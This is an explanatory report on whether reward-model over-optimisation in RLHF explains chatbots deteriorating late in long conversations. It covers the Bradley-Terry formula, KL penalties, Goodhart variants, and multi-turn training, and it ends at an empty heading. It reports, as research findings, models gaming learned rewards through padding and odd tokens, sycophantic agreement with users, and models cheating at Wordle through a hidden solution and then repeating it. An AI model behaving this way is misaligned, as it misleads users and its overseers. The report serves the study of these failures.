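# Reward-model over-optimisation as an explanation of runaway behaviour in long chat sessions

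## Reward models, policies and chat sessions: the background

Chatbots built on large language models sometimes behave well at the start of a conversation but become hostile, repetitive, flattering or unsafe many turns later. Since 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat misbehaved in long conversations, people have asked why this happens and whether the reward used in training could be the cause.

In this report, runaway behaviour means a departure from instructions or safety rules that persists or grows as the conversation continues. A single rude reply followed by normal ones does not count. The explanation considered here is reward-model over-optimisation. Developers train chatbots to achieve a high learned score that only approximates what people want, and optimising too hard for that score can make behaviour worse. Assessing this explanation requires knowing how developers build the score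 and what, if anything, changes inside the model during a chat.

### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) based on the text so far. Pretraining first sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, by training it to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly web text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts everything after pretraining as post-training.

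A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert's online RLHF Book illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and produce fragments of what looks like a web page about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

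The recipe for turning a pretrained model into one that follows instructions became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good replies to prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate these demonstrations (about 13,000 training prompts), using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons, because four replies yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

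Raters compare responses instead of marking them out of ten for two reasons, both reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). People struggle to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful as numbers in synthetic tests.

Ouyang and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which reply people prefer. They built it from a fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number for each prompt and reply. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes a reply to each of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model rather than a person scores the reply, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Researchers call the language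 model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to produce replies that a reward model scores highly.

Developers have since added other training methods alongside RLHF. Lambert's book describes RLHF as one part of post-training, together with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The hypothesis about long chats concerns RLHF, where no such check exists.

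### How comparisons become a score

The link between rankings and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that goes with his book, derives it in a few steps. Suppose each reply has a positive strength p, and a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so write each strength as e to the power of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of A gives

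P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

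Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until these predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a pair changes the weights more when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability.

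Contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time on which of two responses was better. Ouyang and colleagues split them into groups and tested reward models on a group left out of the training. The models predicted that group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, which is close to the level of agreement among the contractors, but they still failed to predict the choice for about three pairs in ten.

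Some of the error comes from the Bradley-Terry formula itself. It assumes that preferences depend only on score differences and that they are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C), and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that both assumptions fail in practice. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling the choices of many raters produces one score that depends on how the developer sampled and labelled the comparisons, not a neutral "human preference". The survey makes the same criticism of direct preference optimisation, a later method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, because it still contains an implicit reward. Lambert's description of the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation rather than a law of nature seems about right.

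### The training objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan would be to train the policy for the highest possible score. Developers typically subtract something first. In the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's reply, and r is the reward model's score. The policy in training is π, and π₀ is a fixed reference copy, often the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average score over many prompts and replies. Maximising this term alone would push the policy towards the highest-scoring replies, including those that score highly only because of errors in the reward model.

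The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference. KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. Each reply contributes the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the policy now gives the reply divided by the probability the reference gave it. A reply that has become ten times as probable contributes 2.3 nats. The KL divergence is the average of these contributions over the replies that the policy writes. The coefficient β sets how many points of reward are deducted per nat. At a β of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, that reply has 0.23 points deducted from its score. A large β holds the policy near the reference, and with β at zero only the score counts.

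*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of reply, and it keeps the replies similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason matters here because a reward model is trained only on the sort of text that raters compared. Ziegler and colleagues, who had used the same penalty a year earlier, warned that if the policy moves far from its starting point, the reward model ends up scoring text quite unlike its training data. They tried to remedy this by collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changed. On one summarising task, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71 per cent of the time. On simpler style tasks, the fresh data made no clear difference.

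### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

Training maximises the proxy reward, a score meant to track a standard called the gold reward. Ideally the gold reward would be people's considered judgement, but asking people thousands of times at every stage of training is expensive, so many experiments use a second, fixed reward model instead. The best-known example is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), in which a reward model with six billion parameters (weights) labelled comparisons in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained policies against the smaller models while tracking how the large model scored the policies' replies. This setup makes the gold reward cheap to measure, but the findings concern single replies, scored by a stand-in for people.

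Optimisation strength is how far training or selection has moved the policy towards high proxy reward, usually measured by the KL divergence from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning is one way to move the policy, and best-of-n is a simpler one. Best-of-n draws n replies and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the weights. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many draws.

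These figures do not transfer between the two methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward, because each training step starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Gao and colleagues also caution that a policy's KL divergence can grow large through changes unrelated to reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add few nats. KL divergence is therefore a fair way to compare runs of one method, but on its own it is a poor measure of whether a chatbot had "too much" training.

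Over-optimisation is the range in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues measured curves in which gold reward first rises with the proxy and later falls. This definition is narrower than everyday use. It excludes cases where both rewards rise but the proxy rises faster, because more training still helps even though the proxy overstates the improvement.

Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does earn more proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy measures the intended goal imperfectly. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding replies that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score through some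 quirk of the reward model. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would not notice either problem.

### Overestimated and overweighted rewards

People who blame a chatbot's conduct on a reward that training "overvalued" may mean either of two faults. The first is an overestimated reward, where the reward model scores some replies above their true worth. The rare tokens are a clear example, since the reward model gives a high score to worthless text.

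Developers of commercial chatbots combine several reward signals, and one of them can be overweighted, counting for too much in the total, even when it measures exactly what it should. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the company's considerations whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and states that the choice of signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the final behaviour.

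Suppose a blunt, correct reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, a flattering, half-wrong one scores 0.4 and 0.9, and all four scores are accurate. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the blunt reply wins by 0.78 to 0.50. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.54. Training on the second total would teach sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, and making either signal more accurate would not prevent it.

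The remedy for an overestimated reward is better comparisons and better reward models, whereas an overweighted reward needs less weight relative to the others. The two problems can be hard to tell apart from the policy's behaviour. If raters favour agreeable replies, the reward model will score flattery highly, and the resulting policy may behave just like one whose developer gave user approval too much weight.

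### What happens during a chat session

All the training described so far ends before a user types the first message. A deployed model's weights are frozen, and as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes, telling a chatbot mid-conversation that it did a good job has no effect on them. Users' reactions can influence a later version if the developer collects them and trains on them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this cycle of training, freezing and release with continual learning, in which weights would change during use.

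Only the input changes during a chat. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its standard interface to the Claude models as stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one request to the next, so the developer's software sends the entire conversation each time. OpenAI likewise describes each request to its models as independent. (Anthropic is testing an option to store the conversation on its own servers so that the software doesn't have to resend it.) The model computes its next reply from the whole history, which it receives as one long sequence of tokens with markers showing who wrote each part.

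At the twentieth turn, the input holds twenty messages from the user and nineteen earlier replies by the model, along with any standing instructions from the operator. The reply at turn t comes from π(· | u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, …, uₜ), where each u is a user message and each y is a reply by the model. The rule π stays the same at every turn, while the text after the bar grows. Anthropic's documentation also allows developers to insert invented replies under the model's name, and the model continues from those too.

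This is enough to change behaviour a good deal within a session. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. According to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, what they learn this way is gone before the next conversation. Within a session, an odd reply at turn eight becomes part of the model's input for turn nine.

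Over-optimisation alone does not explain why a chatbot would start well and then deteriorate. It happens in training, so the policy has been optimised exactly as much at turn one as at turn fifty, and the hypothesis by itself predicts replies that are somewhat off from the start. (An operator could bring a reward model into the session by running best-of-n on live replies, but if n stayed the same from turn to turn, this would not explain why the problems appear late.) The hypothesis also needs a reason why a long transcript exposes a fault that a short one does not.

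InstructGPT's training allows for such a step. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and one score, so no score depended on where a conversation was heading. Chat made up only 8.4 per cent of the prompts in the comparison data. But a policy trained this way would have had little practice at turn fifty even with a perfect reward model, so a failure late in a session is not by itself evidence that the reward model is at fault.

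## Why pushing harder on a learned reward can make behaviour worse

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Most people now know this as Goodhart's law, in the shorter wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

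As a saying, Goodhart's law is too loose to predict much about a chatbot, because it doesn't specify whether the true goal merely stops improving or gets worse, or how much optimisation it takes before either happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Later mathematical work by others models a single reply to a single prompt, although that prompt may contain a whole conversation.

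### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose a reward model's score for a reply equals the reply's true quality plus a random error. Picking the highest-scoring reply then favours both good replies and replies with large positive errors. This is called regressional Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Gao and colleagues derive its size. If worth and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the expected worth of a reply whose proxy score is s is

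E[gold | proxy = s] = s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of a high score is error on average. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, and we use best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. The best of 4 replies scores 1.46 on average, of which 0.73 is true quality. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58, of which 2.29 is true quality. The reward model overstates the second reply by more than three times as much as the first, but the second reply is still much better.

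This kind of error therefore makes the score too high without making the replies worse. Over-optimisation requires gold reward to fall, and under these assumptions it never does. Gao and colleagues point out that the assumptions don't explain the fall they measured, so either their errors were distributed differently or another mechanism was at work.

### Leaving the range of the training data

They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score leads to replies unlike any that the reward model learned from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply once optimisation leaves the typical range.

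A hypothetical example shows how a reward model that looks accurate can fail this way. Suppose a reply of x hundred words has a true worth of x − 0.1x². If raters only compare replies of up to 100 words, the squared term never exceeds 0.1, and a reward model that learned "score equals x" would seem nearly perfect. A policy trained against it will write longer and longer replies. Their true worth rises until 500 words, then falls to zero at 1,000 words, where the reward model gives a score of 10.

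Manheim and Garrabrant call this version model insufficiency, because the learned relationship was a simplification that held only locally. In their other version, a change in regime, the relationship was correct where people observed it, but a different one applies elsewhere. Their example of this second version is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit.

Excessive length is a problem in practice. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, wordiness and politeness among the superficial traits that come to dominate the score where the reward model had little training data.

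Length can also illustrate causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality in the comparisons, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent games the measure for its own ends, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for systems capable of it.

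### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty exists to keep a policy out of these thinly covered regions, and how well it works depends on what the penalised objective rewards. For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over the policy's replies, of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Imagine moving a little probability from one reply to another. Adding probability to reply y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the best policy this rate must be the same for every reply, since otherwise a shift from a reply with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would bring an improvement. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives

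π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective is concave, so this policy is its only maximum. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by an exponential of its reward. Several papers, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), write the same formula with β multiplying the reward instead of dividing it, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation.

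Z cancels when we compare two replies, so the odds of the first against the second are their starting odds times e^(d/β), where d is the first reply's reward minus the second's.

Suppose the starting policy writes a careful reply and an agreeable reply equally often. The careful reply scores 1 point higher on the main reward signal, and the agreeable reply scores 1 point higher on user approval, a second signal with weight w in the total. The agreeable reply therefore leads by w − 1 in total reward, and its probability after training is 1 / (1 + e^(−(w−1)/β)).

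| Weight on approval (w) | Lead of the agreeable reply | Its probability at β = 1 | Its probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 48% | 27% |
| 1.1 | +0.1 | 52% | 73% |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | 62% | 99% |

Which reply becomes more common depends on the weight w, and the size of the change depends on β. At β = 1, raising w from 0.9 to 1.1 has little effect. At β = 0.1, the same change takes the agreeable reply from about a quarter of the output to nearly three quarters, so a developer who optimises hard has much less room for error in choosing weights. Strong optimisation isn't harmful in itself, though, since it makes the careful reply more common when w is 0.9.

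Only the total enters the formula, so the table would look the same if the leads came from overestimated rewards instead.

Assuming equal starting odds also understates how far training can move a policy. If the agreeable reply had started at 1 per cent, a reward lead of 0.5 at β = 0.1 would multiply its odds by 148 and raise its probability to 60 per cent. Training could therefore turn a reply that testers would seldom have seen beforehand into the usual one.

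This describes the optimum, which real training only approaches. PPO comes close if it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and when they varied the penalty, it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier. For a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty did not increase gold reward. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

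There is one firm guarantee when true reward always lies between 0 and R. Aminian and colleagues use a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to show that average true reward can't differ from the starting policy's by more than R · √(KL/2). A policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from its start can gain or lose at most a tenth of the range. By 2 nats the limit equals the whole range and no longer constrains anything.

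### Heavy-tailed errors

The score of a typical reward model has no fixed range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in that case, whether a KL penalty still protects the true goal depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme values are rare but still too likely to ignore.

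A numerical example illustrates their central construction. Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of a reply scoring above x is 1/x³, for x above 1. Replies scoring above 1,000 then occur once in a billion draws. If the policy changes so that they occur once in a thousand draws, without changing the relative probabilities among those replies or among the rest, the average score rises by about 1.5 and the KL divergence is about 0.013 nats. If the policy instead raises the probability of replies scoring above a million to one in a million, the average again rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. Raising the threshold further can bring the KL divergence for the same gain arbitrarily close to zero. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x), a light tail, the same change at either threshold would raise the average by about 1 and produce a KL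 divergence of close to 1 nat.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, there is a policy with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. The proof covers language models if the proxy reward depends only on the finished text, and it doesn't require errors to be independent of true worth. If true worth is light-tailed, it can barely change at such a small KL divergence, so the policy can have an enormous proxy reward and be essentially no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

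The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the result. The policy in the proof is no better or worse than the starting policy, and nearly all of its replies are the same as before, except for a rare one with an extremely high score. This poorly matches a chatbot whose whole manner changes. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training goes, and they think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true worth might grow too.

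The result for light-tailed errors is more reassuring. Weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises expected true worth without limit if error and true worth are independent and both light-tailed, worth has no upper limit, and the total score varies continuously.

They then looked at two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were roughly normal, and so were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a Meta chatbot. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, far less than a heavy tail would allow for the same divergence.

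This is decent evidence that the two models' scores were light-tailed, but it covers only two fairly small models and a tiny part of the possible inputs. A light-tailed total score also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Over-optimisation should not occur when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of a reply's worth, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, and that replies with large positive errors may be worse than average. Without independence, light tails offer little protection. In one of their counterexamples, errors average zero at every level of worth, but only middling replies have any error. The highest scores then go to middling replies, and pushing harder never reaches the best ones. Kwa and colleagues allow that OpenAI's reward models could instead have had heavy-tailed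 errors, which the open models lack.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They assume that error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and solve two cases in which error depends on the goal.

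In the first case, goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising with the proxy whatever the correlation between goal and error, although the proxy becomes almost useless for telling better from worse among the top scorers. In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and its largest values occur where the goal is low, so the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises, which is the strong form. Unexpectedly, it falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, because of the way this example ties errors to the goal. A developer therefore can't predict harm from the thickness of the tail alone, and would also need to know which replies the reward model overrates, since harm follows only if those replies are bad.

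### When training amplifies sycophancy

For sycophancy there is now an exact condition. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and sort the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. They apply the tilted policy to both groups. With the KL coefficient β as above, let p be the starting probability of an endorsing reply, m₁ the average of e^(r/β) over endorsing replies, and m₀ the same average over correcting ones. Then

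change in the probability of endorsing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Training makes the model more sycophantic on a prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, which gives the model some protection, at least while the difference between m₁ and m₀ stays moderate.

When optimisation is weak, the condition depends only on average scores, and sycophancy rises if endorsing replies score higher on average than corrections. When it is strong, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few replies can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose half of the starting replies endorse the belief. Every correction scores 1, while nine in ten endorsing replies score 0 and the rest score 3. Endorsing replies average only 0.3, and at β = 2 training cuts their share from 50 to 45 per cent. With the same reward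 but stronger optimisation, their share rises to 52 per cent at β = 1 and 85 per cent at β = 0.5. A developer who tested only the weakly optimised version would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, but uses a reply's rank among the starting policy's replies instead of the exponential. This rule is exact, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning assumes that training reaches the optimum.

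Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average scores back to the raters. Their measure is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer an endorsing reply to a correcting one, averaged over pairs of such replies. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, endorsing replies score higher on average exactly when this measure is positive. It can be negative even when raters favour endorsement in most pairs, for example if they choose the endorsing reply 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5 per cent of the time in the tenth. If Bradley-Terry fits imperfectly, the conclusion still holds provided the raters' bias is large compared with the misfit.

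Even a reward model that reproduced the raters' preferences perfectly would teach sycophancy if the raters preferred sycophantic answers. This counts as over-optimisation if the gold standard is accuracy, but not if it is the raters' own preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap between what raters choose and what people actually want.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour endorsement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a user's objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Endorsing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then ran best-of-n on a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts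 where endorsement scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one.

The best-of-n result is more persuasive because the measured gap predicted the direction of change in both groups of prompts. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is a less reliable estimate for ordinary use, since the researchers instructed a model to endorse or correct, and a policy without those instructions would write a different mix. The figure also means that the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts.

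The same paper derives a remedy that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of endorsing replies, just large enough to stop training from making them more likely. In the two-reply example with w = 1.5, the penalty would be 0.5 points and the agreeable reply would stay at 50 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't test it. The remedy depends on a detector that reliably recognises endorsement, and a policy trained against a faulty detector could learn to exploit its mistakes.

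The condition applies separately to each prompt, and a prompt can be a dialogue in which the user's belief emerges over several turns. The experiments tested only a brief exchange of this kind, in which the user replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The reward models favoured giving in slightly more often in this case than when the user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start.

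## How a fault learned in training could appear late in a conversation

Since a chatbot's weights stay fixed during a conversation, something in the text must bring out a fault that only shows at turn thirty.

If training reaches the best policy under a KL penalty, it multiplies the odds of a bad reply against an acceptable one by e^(d(h)/β), where h is the whole conversation so far, d(h) is how much higher the reward model scores the bad reply, and β is the fixed KL coefficient. The odds can therefore rise during a chat only if d(h) grows or if the conversation raises the bad reply's odds under the starting policy.

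A fault learned in training can stay mostly hidden until late in a conversation if the starting policy's own odds of showing it rise as the conversation goes on. Suppose training multiplies the starting policy's odds of a fawning reply by the same factor of ten at every turn. If the starting policy would fawn 1 per cent of the time at turn one, the trained policy fawns 9 per cent of the time. If the transcript has raised the starting policy's rate to 10 per cent by turn thirty, the trained policy's rate is 53 per cent. The formula assumes that training reached its optimum for the particular conversation history h, which is doubtful for long conversations that training never included.

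### Reward models on long text

A reward model can also become less accurate as the conversation grows. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reward models picked the better of two replies when given a question and a long context. The first test used four generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of producing only a score. Most did well with contexts under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A chat whose messages average 100 tokens reaches that length after 40 messages.

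Part of the drop probably occurred because the models often failed to give their verdict in the required format on long inputs, which has little to do with preferences. One model scored zero on the longest reasoning problems, far worse than guessing. A conventional reward model can't fail this way, because it always outputs a number. The tests also used documents and reasoning problems rather than chats.

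Tang and colleagues' diagnosis is more relevant to chatbots. They argue that reward models mostly score qualities of the reply itself, such as helpfulness and safety, and give too little weight to whether it fits the context. Such a model could give a high score to a charming reply that breaks an instruction from forty messages earlier, and training a chatbot on those scores would do little to discourage such replies.

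The reward model's errors on long text can cause runaway behaviour only if they favour some kind of bad reply, since errors without a pattern would not push the policy in a particular direction. The developer must also have trained the policy on long conversations. Otherwise the reward model never scored a late turn, and behaviour at turn fifty depends on how habits from short exchanges carry over.

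### Habits that repeat themselves

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling chatbot against a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. During training, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. One such opening is harmless, but in use every "Okay" becomes part of the input for the next reply. The reward model never scored a conversation in which the chatbot's own "Okay" openings had accumulated, because the earlier replies in the training conversations came from a dataset.

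Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, including patterns they produced themselves. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted the word "purple" into a speech model's conversation, where it had not come up before. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model repeated it over the next 20 seconds. When the models got stuck repeating a word without this prompting, that word had usually been growing more frequent beforehand.

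Something similar happens in text. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that a model's final answer usually closely resembles its previous reply, about as closely when the earlier conversation was poor as when it was good. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), chatbots talked to copies of themselves. One conversation about medical marijuana began with remarks such as "You're absolutely right" and ended with repeated declarations of "shared principles". The effect is probably worse between two agreeable chatbots than with a human user, who can change the subject.

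More serious misconduct can persist in the same way. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. Three of the five models cheated, often only after several games, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

This repetition doesn't require a faulty reward, because pretraining already teaches a model to continue patterns. A faulty reward only has to supply the habit that gets repeated. Training can also make repetition worse even when no learned reward is at fault. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on single answers tended to repeat a wrong answer when told to try again, while a pretrained model revised its answer. The questions had correct answers, so a model could become repetitive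 without exploiting errors in a learned score.

### Scoring one reply at a time

Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time, so it can reward immediate approval at the expense of the rest of the conversation. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, a report on research into emotional harm from chatbots, points out that raters who score single responses never see effects that build up over a relationship.

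Suppose an agreeable reply scores 0.9 and a candid one 0.7, but agreeing lowers the score of each later reply by 0.1, perhaps because the user becomes more attached to a mistaken idea. Training on single replies favours agreement by 0.2 points. With four turns left, agreeing lowers later scores by a total of 0.4, so a score for the whole conversation would favour candour by 0.2. If raters saw only one reply, training would still favour agreement even with a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly. The remedy in this case is to change what is scored, because optimising less would only weaken the effect.

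*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proposed asking for preferences between whole conversations. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few turn-by-turn comparisons of this kind of training with the usual kind. The experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot, with a larger Llama model playing the user for up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's on 500 test prompts.

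The versions below all used the same reward model. They differed in where the earlier replies in the training conversations came from, and in whether training improved only the last reply or could improve any reply based on how the whole conversation turned out. The figures are win rates against the original model.

| Earlier replies in training | Reply that training improves | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
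|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a dataset | Last reply | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| From a dataset | Any reply | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% |
| The model's own | Last reply | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| The model's own | Any reply | 54.6% | 57.8% | 59.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the fall in the top row is clear and the rise in the bottom row is less certain. When direct preference optimisation replaced the method used in the first three rows, training on the model's own conversations gained about four points at turn five, and optimising for the whole conversation gained almost nothing.

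Gao, Zhan and colleagues attribute the fall to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a model trains on and those it meets in use. A model trained on conversations in which someone else wrote the earlier replies has never had to continue from its own. Since the reward model was the same throughout, a worse reward model can't explain why the top row lost its advantage. Covariate shift is a rival explanation to over-optimisation, because it would make late turns worse even with an accurate reward.

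The same paper also contains a hint of over-optimisation. In a second experiment, with the user's questions fixed in advance, the method in the top row earned a higher reward-model score than the one in the bottom row (0.93 against 0.87) and moved further from its starting policy (a KL divergence of 122 against 93). But its win rate was lower (70 per cent against 80). The methods differ in more than optimisation strength, though, and both experiments measured the quality of replies rather than runaway behaviour.

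Training on conversations doesn't remove over-optimisation. In a further experiment, Baldo and colleagues had their counselling chatbot write up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarded it on the average of their scores. The reward model now received the policy's earlier replies as input, so it could have penalised the repetition. Scores on MindEval, an external benchmark of multi-turn counselling, still rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Several habits seen in single-reply training appeared again, including stacked questions. The scores cover whole conversations, so they can't show whether the decline was worse at late turns.

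### Optimisation within a session

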